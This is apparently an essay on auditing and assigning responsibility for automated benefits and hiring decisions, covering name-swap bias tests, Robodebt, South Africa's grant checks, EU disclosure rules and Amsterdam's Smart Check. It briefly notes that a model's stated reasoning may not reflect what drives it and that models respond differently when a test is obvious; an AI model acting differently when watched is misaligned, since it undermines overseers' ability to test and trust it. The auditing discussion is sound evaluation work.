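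Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect what drives its behaviour, but whether it does needs testing. Stated reasons still help a caseworker catch factual mistakes, such as a reference to a payslip that is not in the file. Some newer decision models give no reasons, only an answer and a confidence score. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) audits twelve of these models and warns that the score makes a biased decision look measured and trustworthy.

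### A test any deployer can run

Comparing decisions on nearly identical files avoids having to trust the reasons:

1. Take 200 closed cases, including many near the cut-off, and use the exact model version, instructions and file format that staff will use.
2. Run every file twice without changes. This shows how often the decision varies by itself.
3. Change one personal detail, such as the name, and run the files again. Send each version separately.
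4. Restore the detail, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and run the files once more. If the model ranks people or picks from a list, change the order as well.
5. For each change, count how many decisions differ from the first run, and in which direction.

Separate requests matter because models often respond differently when a test is obvious. When Lukk's appeals appeared side by side and differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model always split the money equally. It did so in only 2% of the race comparisons when the appeals also described different situations.

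The results might look like this:

| Change | Decisions that differ | Refusal to approval | Approval to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Name | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Wording of the instructions | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The new name turns 24 refusals into approvals and 6 approvals into refusals, a net rise of 18 approvals out of 200, or 9 percentage points. If the direction of each change were random, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 700 tests, so the agency should not use the system as it stands. The rewording favours nobody overall, but it changes 40 decisions. Since 12 decisions changed even when the agency altered nothing, the new wording accounts for only about 28 of the 40. No one would defend wording as a reason to pay or refuse, so the agency could send cases whose result changes between runs to a caseworker.

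All versions of the instructions must be tested on the same files. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the instructions seemed to turn the result against Black applicants, but the two groups had received different applications. The effect vanished when the researchers compared results on the same applications. They also planted known gaps in some rankings to check that their method could find them, and a deployer can do the same.

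The test is limited because a name is a weak signal of ethnicity, and changing it cannot show whether the rubric itself puts a group at a disadvantage. Under Rubric B, the model might refuse more disabled applicants because fewer of them can expect a wage next month, even if it ignores every name. The agency also needs to compare real outcomes between groups. It should repeat the whole test whenever the model changes, and use a dated version of the model where one exists, because companies often update a model without changing its name.

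### Whether written instructions are easier to check

Defenders of these systems can argue that the rules are at least readable. More people can object to a sentence that tells the model to mark down people who quit their jobs than to a weight of 0.12 on one of a hundred variables. OpenAI makes this argument for its own principles, saying that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy. *Claude's Constitution* also says that clear rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to spot, but it generally favours cultivating good judgement because rules cannot anticipate every case.

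The argument is right about goals. An outsider who read rubrics A and B would see at once that they serve different purposes.

A system's written instructions are a weaker guide to its results. Anyone who read the warnings in Karvonen and Marks's prompts would have expected no racial gap, and would probably not have guessed that a company description could produce one. An agency can test how well the instructions predict decisions by giving outsiders the instructions and 50 closed files, half of them approved, and asking them to predict each decision. If they get 45 right, the instructions explain most of what the system does, whereas 30 is little better than guessing.

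A short points table would easily pass this test, since anyone can add up the points. The agency could therefore use the language model only to extract facts from the file, such as the date of an eviction notice, along with the sentence that contains each one. A caseworker could check these facts against the file in a minute or two, and a published table would turn them into a score. This would not work for criteria that need judgement, such as whether one payment will solve the problem, so the agency would have to leave those to staff or keep testing how the model handles them.

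## Who is responsible for which choice

If the benefits agency refuses an emergency payment under rubric B, the applicant may reasonably ask who is responsible. A caseworker sent the letter, a manager approved the weights, an analyst wrote the instructions and a company trained the model. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held people responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it.

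Both conditions, control and foresight, come in degrees. A caseworker who may override a score but has 15 minutes per file has some control, though not much. Foresight has to include what a person could have learned with reasonable effort, or officials could escape responsibility by not reading the test results.

| Choice | Who usually controls it | What that person can find out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
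| Goal and target variable | Senior officials, with analysts | For whom the measure departs from the goal |
| Variables | Analysts | How much accuracy the model loses without a contested variable |
| Fairness principle | Senior officials or an elected body | How each principle would have affected last year's applicants |
| Cut-off | Managers, or the developer by default | How many people the system would wrongly flag |
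| What happens if nobody responds | Managers and software designers | How many people never reply |
| A single decision | A caseworker | The facts in the file, given time to read it |
| Continued use | The head of the agency | Complaints, overturned decisions and audit results |

The caseworker knows the most about an applicant but can change only that person's result, while an analyst can change thousands of results without reading a file. Bellenguez and colleagues argue that as tools become more effective, part of the responsibility moves from the decision-maker to the analyst. So it seems fair to hold analysts responsible for what testing could have revealed and caseworkers for what they had time to see in the file. When a caseworker finds a case the rule does not fit, managers are responsible for making sure someone who can change the rule hears about it.

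Being responsible can mean deserving blame or owing an explanation. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose consequences.

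### How averaging created debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, commonly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. By law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, but the tax office's data usually gave only a total for a longer period. The department's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the department relied on the average and demanded repayment.

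Suppose someone earns $26,000 from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. The software spreads the earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 in each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

| Each fortnight from January to June | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
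|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $550 − (0.5 × $900) = $100 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt is 13 × $450 = $5,850, although this person owes nothing. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the demand to $6,435.

Another person with the same yearly total could really owe the $5,850. If they earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year but reported no earnings while on benefits, the average would be correct. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so a discrepancy is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a debt. Exact employment dates would have prevented the error, but employers only had to state the financial year.

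Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 such discrepancies a year and could ask employers for details. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, about 14 times as many per year, which staff could handle only by dropping most of those checks. These figures come from the overview by a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Recipients now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff also left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

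### When nobody seems responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm that nobody is responsible for. People hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could predict. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

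The particular results of an automated system can be hard to predict. Few people would have predicted that adding a description of Meta to a prompt would create racial gaps in a model's hiring decisions. But a person can know that a system is unpredictable without knowing how it will fail. Someone who lets an unfamiliar dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if they couldn't have predicted which child. Likewise, an employer that uses an untested model is responsible for not testing it. Robodebt did not depend on machine learning, and anyone could have predicted the effect of its averaging with simple arithmetic.

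The problem of many hands, which Helen Nissenbaum discussed in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), better explains what happened in Australia. When many people each contribute a part, there may be no one who both controls and understands the whole. Staff at Human Services designed the averaging, while lawyers at another department, Social Services, knew that it might conflict with the law. Finance officials examined the savings, and ministers approved a summary.

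Nissenbaum saw the problem of many hands as an obstacle to accountability and did not accept it as an excuse. A person is not necessarily less responsible because others are responsible too. If five officials could each have stopped a scheme they knew to be unlawful, each is fully responsible for failing to stop it. The problem is hardest when each person acted reasonably on the information they had. Even then, whoever divided up the work can be asked why nobody was responsible for combining that information.

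### When the wrong person gets the blame

Kirsten Martin argues in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (2019) that developers who design a system so that its users cannot take responsibility for a decision take on that responsibility themselves. This fits Robodebt well, because a compliance officer used to decide whether the evidence supported a debt. The people who removed that step took over the officer's duty to get the decision right.

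The argument is less convincing when a client orders the design. A contractor told to build a system without human review may share the responsibility, but the client made the choice. A developer might also try to avoid responsibility by adding a reviewer who has no real power.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A caseworker who signs 150 recommendations a week without time to read the files is in this position. Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules includes a similar warning.

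The idea does not excuse every front-line worker. A caseworker who has the time and authority to correct an obvious mistake but ignores it deserves some blame. The idea also fits Robodebt only loosely, because the inquiries mostly criticised senior officials and ministers. Recipients suffered for the system's mistakes, because they had to pay if they could not prove the software wrong.

Buying a system can also hide who is responsible. In *Procurement as Policy* (2019), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that agencies treat machine learning systems as ordinary purchases even though they contain policy choices. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that flags a case as a likely error when its score passes a default cut-off of 0.5. If the scores are calibrated, that cut-off treats wrong flags and missed errors as equally bad. If officials put this judgment in a regulation, they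 might have to consult the public and defend it in court, but they may never notice it when it comes as a default setting.

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make such choices openly, with expert advice and public participation. Under their argument, the agency still shares responsibility with the vendor, because it can ask about the cut-off, change it in the contract or refuse to buy. The vendor's share is larger if it conceals the setting or misdescribes its effects. Better purchasing rules would not have been enough to prevent Robodebt, because public servants devised it themselves.

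### Whom the inquiries held responsible

Public criticism of Robodebt was widespread by the end of 2016. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. It continued until 2019, when the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. AAP News' *Grossly disappointing* reports that the scheme had recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people.

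The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. According to passages quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, it found that Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services in early 2015 and later prime minister, failed to make sure that Cabinet was properly informed and that the proposal was lawful. It also found that another minister, Alan Tudge, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

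A sealed chapter referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body at first decided not to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. The results appeared in March 2026 in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which also made the sealed findings public:

| Person and role | What the Royal Commission found or suspected | Anti-corruption finding |
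|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Helped to write a proposal that hid the averaging from Cabinet | Corrupt: misled Social Services officials about the averaging |
| Serena Wilson, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt: misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
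| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legality in 2018 | Not corrupt |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Was knowingly involved in misleading Cabinet, and tried to keep the unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | Not corrupt |
| Scott Morrison, minister | May have known that the proposal was misleading, or dishonestly avoided asking | Not corrupt |

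The two inquiries disagreed most clearly about what Morrison could have known. In February 2015 he signed a document warning that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked what had changed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission replied that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in Morrison's budget submission, and that ministers have to rely on their departments' advice. If he had asked, officials would probably have told him that the department now understood the scheme better and considered it lawful. Some of them honestly believed this, because staff had long used averaging when they could find no other evidence. Morrison has said that he relied on the advice and that it was wrong.

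This reply is persuasive against the charge of dishonesty, but less persuasive as a general account of ministerial responsibility. A minister who cannot check 51 proposals can still require each one to include its legal advice. The anti-corruption report itself concludes that competent independent advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation.

Neither Withnell nor Wilson faces prosecution as a result of the investigation. Both had to give evidence to it, but a criminal court could not use that evidence against them. The investigators considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

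The report also quotes Justice Bernard Murphy, who ruled on a class action by recipients. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. A finding that someone should have known can justify criticism, compensation and a change in the rules, but a finding of dishonesty usually requires proof of what the person knew.

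The government settled that class action in 2020 for $112 million in compensation and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a planned law to exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax and income tests. The investigations recommended in the sealed chapter have all finished, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Wright (2026) reports in *No more Robodebt* that a private member's bill from September 2026 would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review for automated government decisions.

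### South Africa's grant checks

A court can also strike down a design choice without deciding which official deserves blame. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant, now 370 rand (about US$23) a month, in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. Regulations passed in April 2022 made applications and appeals online-only and in many cases treated the results of automated bank and database checks as final.

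One check treated any bank deposit as a sign of income. Suppose a woman with no earnings receives 500 rand from her sister to buy shoes for the sister's child. The software would count this money as income, although she cannot spend it on food. It would also count a loan as income. As in Robodebt, officials used a poor proxy for income and left poor people to correct the result. The error was easy to foresee, since most people have at some time received money that was not income.

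The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). This drop does not show how many applications were wrongly refused, because some applicants may have had other income. In January 2025, the High Court ruled for the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. The court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated checks.

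The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026. An advantage of the High Court's approach is that applicants did not need to prove what any official knew. It put responsibility on the state, which had made the rules and could change them. But a ruling against a regulation may leave it unclear who chose the bank check or whether anyone warned against it, so the same people could make a similar mistake in the next scheme.

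### Whether naming people makes them defensive

A serious objection to naming the people behind each choice is that officials who expect blame may hide their doubts, avoid written records and defend a bad system for longer. An organisation can also dismiss one person and leave everything else unchanged. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* argues that fixing the system will take much more than the findings against two officials.

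Robodebt supports both parts of the objection. Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of a response to the Ombudsman when disclosing it would have embarrassed two departments. The anti-corruption report attributes Withnell's conduct partly to a rushed timetable, pressure from a superior, colleagues' ignorance of social security law and their failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. Speaking up may be risky even after a scheme has ended. Neilson (2026) reports in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* that in July 2026 a staff member at Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, alleged mistreatment for taking part in the Royal Commission.

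Most institutional causes are also choices that somebody made, such as setting the timetable or not consulting the lawyers. A good record should include those decisions and who made them. Leaving out all the names would protect senior people most, because the public can usually see only the caseworker who signed the letter.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of psychological experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people who learn only after a decision that they must justify it tend to defend it. People think more self-critically if they know beforehand that they will have to explain their decision process to an audience whose views they do not know. An agency should therefore record who is responsible before a system launches, and judge people mainly on whether they sought and considered the evidence. An official who recorded a reasonable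 doubt should be better off than one who kept quiet, even if the system later fails.

### A record of who decided what

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended standards for documenting important decisions, and a record of the assumptions behind plans to recover benefits. An agency could combine the two in one table:

1. List the choices before launch, including the timetable and what happens to people who do not reply.
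2. For each choice, name the person who made it and the person who approved it, with their posts and the date.
3. Record what evidence each of them saw, and what they could have obtained but did not.
4. Name the post that can change the choice now, and explain how caseworkers and claimants can reach it.
5. Update the table when someone leaves or new evidence arrives, and keep the old versions.

For Robodebt, part of the table might have looked like this:

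| Choice | Who made it | Who approved it | What they could have known | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue 866,857 old discrepancies (2015) | Human Services staff | Cabinet's budget committee | Staff had already reviewed the files most likely to contain large debts | Cabinet |
| Use averaged income as proof (2015) | Human Services staff, including Withnell | Morrison approved further development; the committee approved a text that omitted averaging | Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law | Human Services could stop averaging; only Parliament could make it lawful |
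| Raise a debt if nobody replies (2015–16) | Human Services staff | The committee, as part of the scheme | Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40% of people made contact | Human Services |
| Resume the scheme after criticism (2017) | Human Services | No outside approval, though the Ombudsman had found the scheme lawful | The 2014 advice, and public warnings that averaging was inaccurate | Ministers and the head of Human Services |

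The dates matter because decision-makers knew more later on. The budget committee approved the scheme in March 2015, so it could not have relied on the later pilot results. Human Services had those results before the full launch in September 2016, and could have predicted that most people would not reply. If 60% did not reply, that would be about 520,000 of the 866,857 cases in the original plan.

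The approval column needs the most care because approval covers only what the approver knew about. The committee approved Robodebt based on a proposal that omitted its use of averaging. The agency could ask the approver to explain what would happen to someone who worked for half the year, claimed benefits for the other half and never received the letter, and accept the signature only if the approver can answer.

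## Making the human choices visible

A record of who made each choice helps claimants only if someone outside the agency can read it. Claimants usually get a letter about their own case, which can explain that case fully without explaining why the system works as it does.

Suppose the invented benefits agency uses a points table and flags every application that scores 60 or more. It sends one applicant this explanation:

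| Fact in the file | Points |
|---|---|
| Two changes of address in a year | 25 |
| An overpayment three years ago | 25 |
| A missing payslip | 12 |
| Total | 62 |

The applicant can check each fact, add up the points and see that with the payslip the total would have been 50, too low for a flag. This fully explains the result, but it does not tell the applicant that the agency counts only overpayments as errors, that dropping addresses from the table would have lost it one in 60 of the errors it found, or that a manager set the cut-off at 60 because staff have time for 150 files. Someone who thinks the table itself is unfair, not just the way staff applied it, needs those facts.

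### The right to an explanation

European data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the check had used and how. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be.

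A company can no longer refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. But the right to an explanation covers only one person's result, so the agency's letter about 62 points would probably satisfy it.

*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) explains that such letters, by telling people what would have changed their result, take for granted that the system should judge them by those variables. The letters can also mislead people about discrimination. If postcode stands in for ethnicity, ethnicity will not appear in anybody's letter. An applicant who learns that a different ethnicity would have changed the result may suspect prejudice, even if the developer included ethnicity to make error rates more equal. Only a comparison across many people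 can show whether the system discriminates.

### What to disclose about the design

Nicholas Diakopoulos, who uses "human involvement" in the wide sense that includes design choices, organised a workshop in 2015 for about 50 people from the news media and universities. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, he sorts their ideas about what to disclose into five categories:

- **Human involvement:** the goal, who controls the system, and who is accountable for it.
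- **Data:** their quality, where they came from, and how people labelled them.
- **The model:** its variables and weights, the assumptions behind it, and the alternatives its designers considered.
- **Inferences:** error rates, margins of error, and what the organisation does about known errors.
- **Presence:** whether an algorithm is in use at all.

Human involvement is only one item to disclose, but the others contain human choices too. Diakopoulos makes this point about the model and asks for the reasons behind the weights as well as the weights themselves. An organisation that writes "a caseworker makes the final decision" under human involvement has therefore disclosed very few of the human choices involved.

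The disclosure Diakopoulos asks for does not include source code, just as published crash-test results do not reveal how a car was engineered and restaurant inspection scores do not include recipes. The comparison works well for error rates. It works less well for the target variable, because people agree on what a bad crash is but disagree about what should count as an error on a benefits form.

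Loi and colleagues build the reasons into their proposal, which they call design publicity. An organisation should publish what the public needs in order to judge whether the system's decisions are justified. They divide this into four parts and apply most of them to a stadium that scans faces at the gate to keep out terrorists:

| Part | What the organisation discloses | At the stadium |
|---|---|---|
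| Value | The goal and its moral limits | Prevent an attack, without unfairness or too much disruption |
| Translation | How the goal became something a computer can measure | Admitting a terrorist counts as exactly as bad as turning away an innocent fan |
| Performance | How well it works, and how anyone tested that | Error rates by race and gender, and the kinds of photograph used |
| Consistency | Proof that the same rule applies to everyone | For example, a log showing that guards exempt nobody |

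Outsiders most often lack the translation. Suppose 50,000 people arrive at a stadium and one is a terrorist. A face-recognition system that stops the terrorist and 50 innocent fans makes 50 mistakes, while admitting everybody makes only one. By the vendor's measure, the stadium would do better to switch the system off. A security expert could see this problem once the vendor published how it weighs the two kinds of mistake, but a fan couldn't see it from an explanation of why the camera matched their face.

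Loi and colleagues also argue that if the goals are justified and the organisation applies the rule consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, even those based on wrong predictions. This seems right for predictions that nobody could have improved with reasonable effort or expense, but it does not justify leaving a known mistake uncorrected. If an applicant's payslip was in the file all along, the agency can correct the mistake without giving them special treatment, because it could do the same for everyone in that position. Consistency also requires the organisation to announce when it changes a model, because two identical applicants may otherwise get different results in March and April without knowing why.

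In *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) pay more attention to the reader. They define moral transparency as a situation in which a particular audience can find, obtain and understand enough relevant information to judge how a system supports or conflicts with certain values. An organisation that publishes a thousand pages nobody can follow is open without achieving this, while a leak can achieve it against the organisation's wishes. The information needed depends on the audience, since a caseworker needs to know the limits of a score and an auditor may need the training data.

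### Which instruments show which choices

Organisations and outsiders already have several ways to make design choices visible. They differ in who writes the account and who may read it.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who can read it | What it shows best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | Usually anyone, but mainly other developers | Intended use, test data, errors by group | The deployer's goal, defaults and staffing |
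| UK transparency record | The public body that uses the system | Anyone | Purpose, responsible official, supplier, the role of staff | The cut-off and the fairness principle |
| Dutch register entry | The public body that uses the system | Anyone | Purpose, data sources, steps after a flag | How the developer defined the target |
| Records request and outside audit | Journalists or researchers | The requester, then the public | Any choice that somebody wrote down | Tests that nobody ran |
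| Annex IV file | The developer | Authorities | The main choices and the reasons for them | Choices the deployer makes later |

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. A good one includes the cut-off and compares error rates between groups. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2024 and found that developers filled in the section on training most often and were much less likely to complete those on limitations and evaluation. Even a complete card describes a model before an agency has decided how to use it.

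The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard makes the public body responsible for disclosure. Each record has a short summary for the general public and a longer part for specialists, with fields for the previous process and the alternatives the body considered. Such a record is closer to design publicity than a model card is. A department could still complete the record without stating how many people the system wrongly flags.

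Records requests can reveal choices that an organisation would not volunteer. Diakopoulos describes a 1992 case in which the US Federal Highway Administration had to disclose how it weighted the factors in its safety ratings for transport carriers. But American law does not oblige agencies to create documents they do not have. Diakopoulos therefore suggests a law under which the public could submit test cases and the agency would have to run them and publish the output. In Europe, too, the relevant records may not exist. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias, so no records request could have produced those results.

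### The file that authorities will see

The EU's AI Act requires developers to prepare a technical file before selling a high-risk system, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the developer must document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The developer must also state what the system optimises for, how it handled trade-offs in meeting the Act's requirements, and why the performance measures are appropriate. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports.

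Such a file for Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, should have contained nearly everything that outsiders later wanted to know. But the public would have had no right to read it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, describes the file's readers as national authorities and the bodies that certify systems. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. Applicants and journalists have access to a public database with much shorter entries.

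The same regulation delayed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services. The European Commission had proposed to make the start date depend on whether technical standards were ready, and it is reasonable not to enforce rules that developers cannot yet interpret. The treatment of existing systems is harder to defend, because a system already in use before the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

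Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a vendor who has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without new duties. A company could therefore sell an unchanged hiring tool to new employers in 2029 without an Annex IV file. A benefits agency can require the file in its contract with the developer even if the law does not, and publish the part about design choices.

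### Smart Check in the register and in the city's files

Amsterdam published an entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register and answered a records request from Lighthouse Reports. Both sources describe the same model, so comparing them shows how much each form of disclosure reveals.

| Choice | Register entry | What the request uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer needless investigations, fewer residents in debt, affordable benefits | Also a larger share of investigated applications rejected, and better results than caseworkers |
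| Target | Whether an application is "research-worthy", with no definition | A label from past investigations, which the city admitted was subjective |
| Variables | 15, described by type, such as information about assets | The individual variables and the code |
| Fairness principle | More equal treatment "on almost all sensitive characteristics", with no measure | Equal false positive share, with the city's reasons for choosing it |
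| Cut-off | Not given | 0.56 |
| Correction for bias | Not given | Reweighted training data, for nationality only |
| What staff do after a flag | Each step, from the first check to the final decision | Less detail |

The register is better at explaining the role of staff. It says that one employee checks whether a flag is justified, a second investigates, and a third makes the final decision. It also mentions training and instructions meant to stop staff from trusting the model too much. A resident wondering whether a computer could refuse their application would get a clear answer.

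The entry contains almost no information about what determined who got flagged. Under "Technical design", the city repeats word for word the advantages it listed earlier. Even a statistician could not tell from the entry which kinds of error the city had compared, so readers cannot check the claim about more equal treatment.

The entry is also out of date in a way that favours the city. It is marked "out of use", and the city last changed it in September 2025, almost two years after stopping the pilot. Yet it still contains the claim that the model is better than staff at recognising applications worth investigating, which the pilot did not support. The entry shows that the city stopped using Smart Check, but not that the system worked badly.

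Lighthouse Reports sent its records request in January 2023, and Amsterdam complied at once. Similar material had taken the newsroom more than a year to obtain elsewhere. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The results covered eight ways of grouping applicants in three datasets, before and after the reweighting. Diakopoulos wanted to make a similar arrangement compulsory.

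Readers still had to take some of the city's analysis on trust. When the city repeated parts of it, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the conclusions stayed the same. Saving the code and the exact split would have taken the city almost no effort and removed the doubt.

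### What Allegheny's score estimates

In Allegheny County the information is public, but the page most people are likely to read describes the screening tool's target differently from the technical documents. On that page, the county currently says the tool estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". The tool actually predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home.

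The county has stated this correctly elsewhere. On an earlier page about the tool, it explained that a higher score meant a greater chance of "future out-of-home placement". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also writes on its data site that the tool predicts foster care placement. In a 2024 paper, the department described the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order removal, which connects safety and removal without confusing them.

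Harm and removal overlap, but a child can suffer harm no one reports, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home. Suppose that of 1,000 referred children, 150 are in serious danger and a court will remove 100, of whom 60 are in serious danger. A tool that predicted removal perfectly would give its highest scores to those 100, including the 40 who are not in serious danger, and would miss 90 of the 150 who are. A parent or county councillor who took the web page literally would think this tool was perfect at finding children in danger.

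The developers' 2019 report on the second version is more careful than the web page. In it, Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on removals may predict how the system responds to a family rather than the underlying risk. They also explain why they dropped the first version's second target, which was whether anyone would report the child again. High scores on it could reflect custody disputes in which relatives kept calling, and reports were the most racially uneven step in the process. Comparing the scores with hospital records also suggested that this target added nothing useful. Disclosure of a design choice should name the rejected option and give reasons that a critic can examine, as the developers do here.

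Publishing results also lets readers disagree with the developers. To check that high scores reflected danger and not something else, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared them with later hospital visits for cancer, which maltreatment should not affect. Across all children, a high-risk flag had no clear link with cancer, and they concluded that the tool identified only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. But their table supports this conclusion less clearly than they suggest. Among children who were not Black, a flag was associated with 1.68 times the odds of a visit for cancer, compared with 1.60 for injuries from abuse. The cancer figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.16 to 2.43, and it is one of several comparisons, so chance may explain it. It may also be that families with a seriously ill child meet more professionals who might report them.

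Even if the county's public web page has to be short, it has room for "the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years", which an ordinary reader can understand. Hayes and colleagues count findability as part of transparency, and give the example of important information in a footnote to a report that hardly appears in search results. A correct definition in a methodology report has a similar weakness if the main page contains a different one.

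### Whether anyone reads disclosures

Few people read documents of this kind, even ones that concern them directly. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Someone applying for emergency help with the rent seems unlikely to study an algorithm register.

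A register can be useful even if few people read it. One journalist, lawyer or opposition councillor who understands an entry can raise the matter for thousands of people. But experts have to choose what to examine. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing Smart Check, and no newsroom could do that for every system in a national register. Clear entries would help experts choose, because they could see in ten minutes which systems lack a stated cut-off or have never been tested for bias. Applicants need something much shorter, such as two sentences in the decision letter about what the system predicts and how often it is wrong.

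Even an expert cannot examine a system that is missing from the register. The British government made transparency records compulsory for its departments in 2024, but they were slow to comply, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records by January 2025. The number has risen since, but it does not show how many tools departments have left out. By early 2023, the charity Public Law Project had found more than 40 automated tools, largely through records requests, while the official collection contained fewer than ten.

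In 2026 outsiders still had trouble getting basic figures, as the Department for Work and Pensions' reply to an MP showed. A simple test of completeness would be to list the tools named in parliamentary answers, contracts and news reports, then check whether each has a record that includes error rates. The government could publish the result every year.

### Whether disclosure helps people cheat

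Agencies often refuse to publish details because claimants might use them to avoid detection. Colombia provides good evidence that this can happen. It used a poverty score to decide who qualified for social programmes, and local officials learned the formula in 1997. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover showed in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) that a suspicious number of households then began to score just on the eligible side of the cut-off. The pattern fitted the incentives of local politicians, who could gain votes by making people eligible.

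The case supports keeping some formulas confidential, but not hiding them from the public alone. Much of the manipulation seems to have come from people in local government who would know the formula under almost any secrecy policy. Regular random checks of the recorded answers would have addressed the problem more directly.

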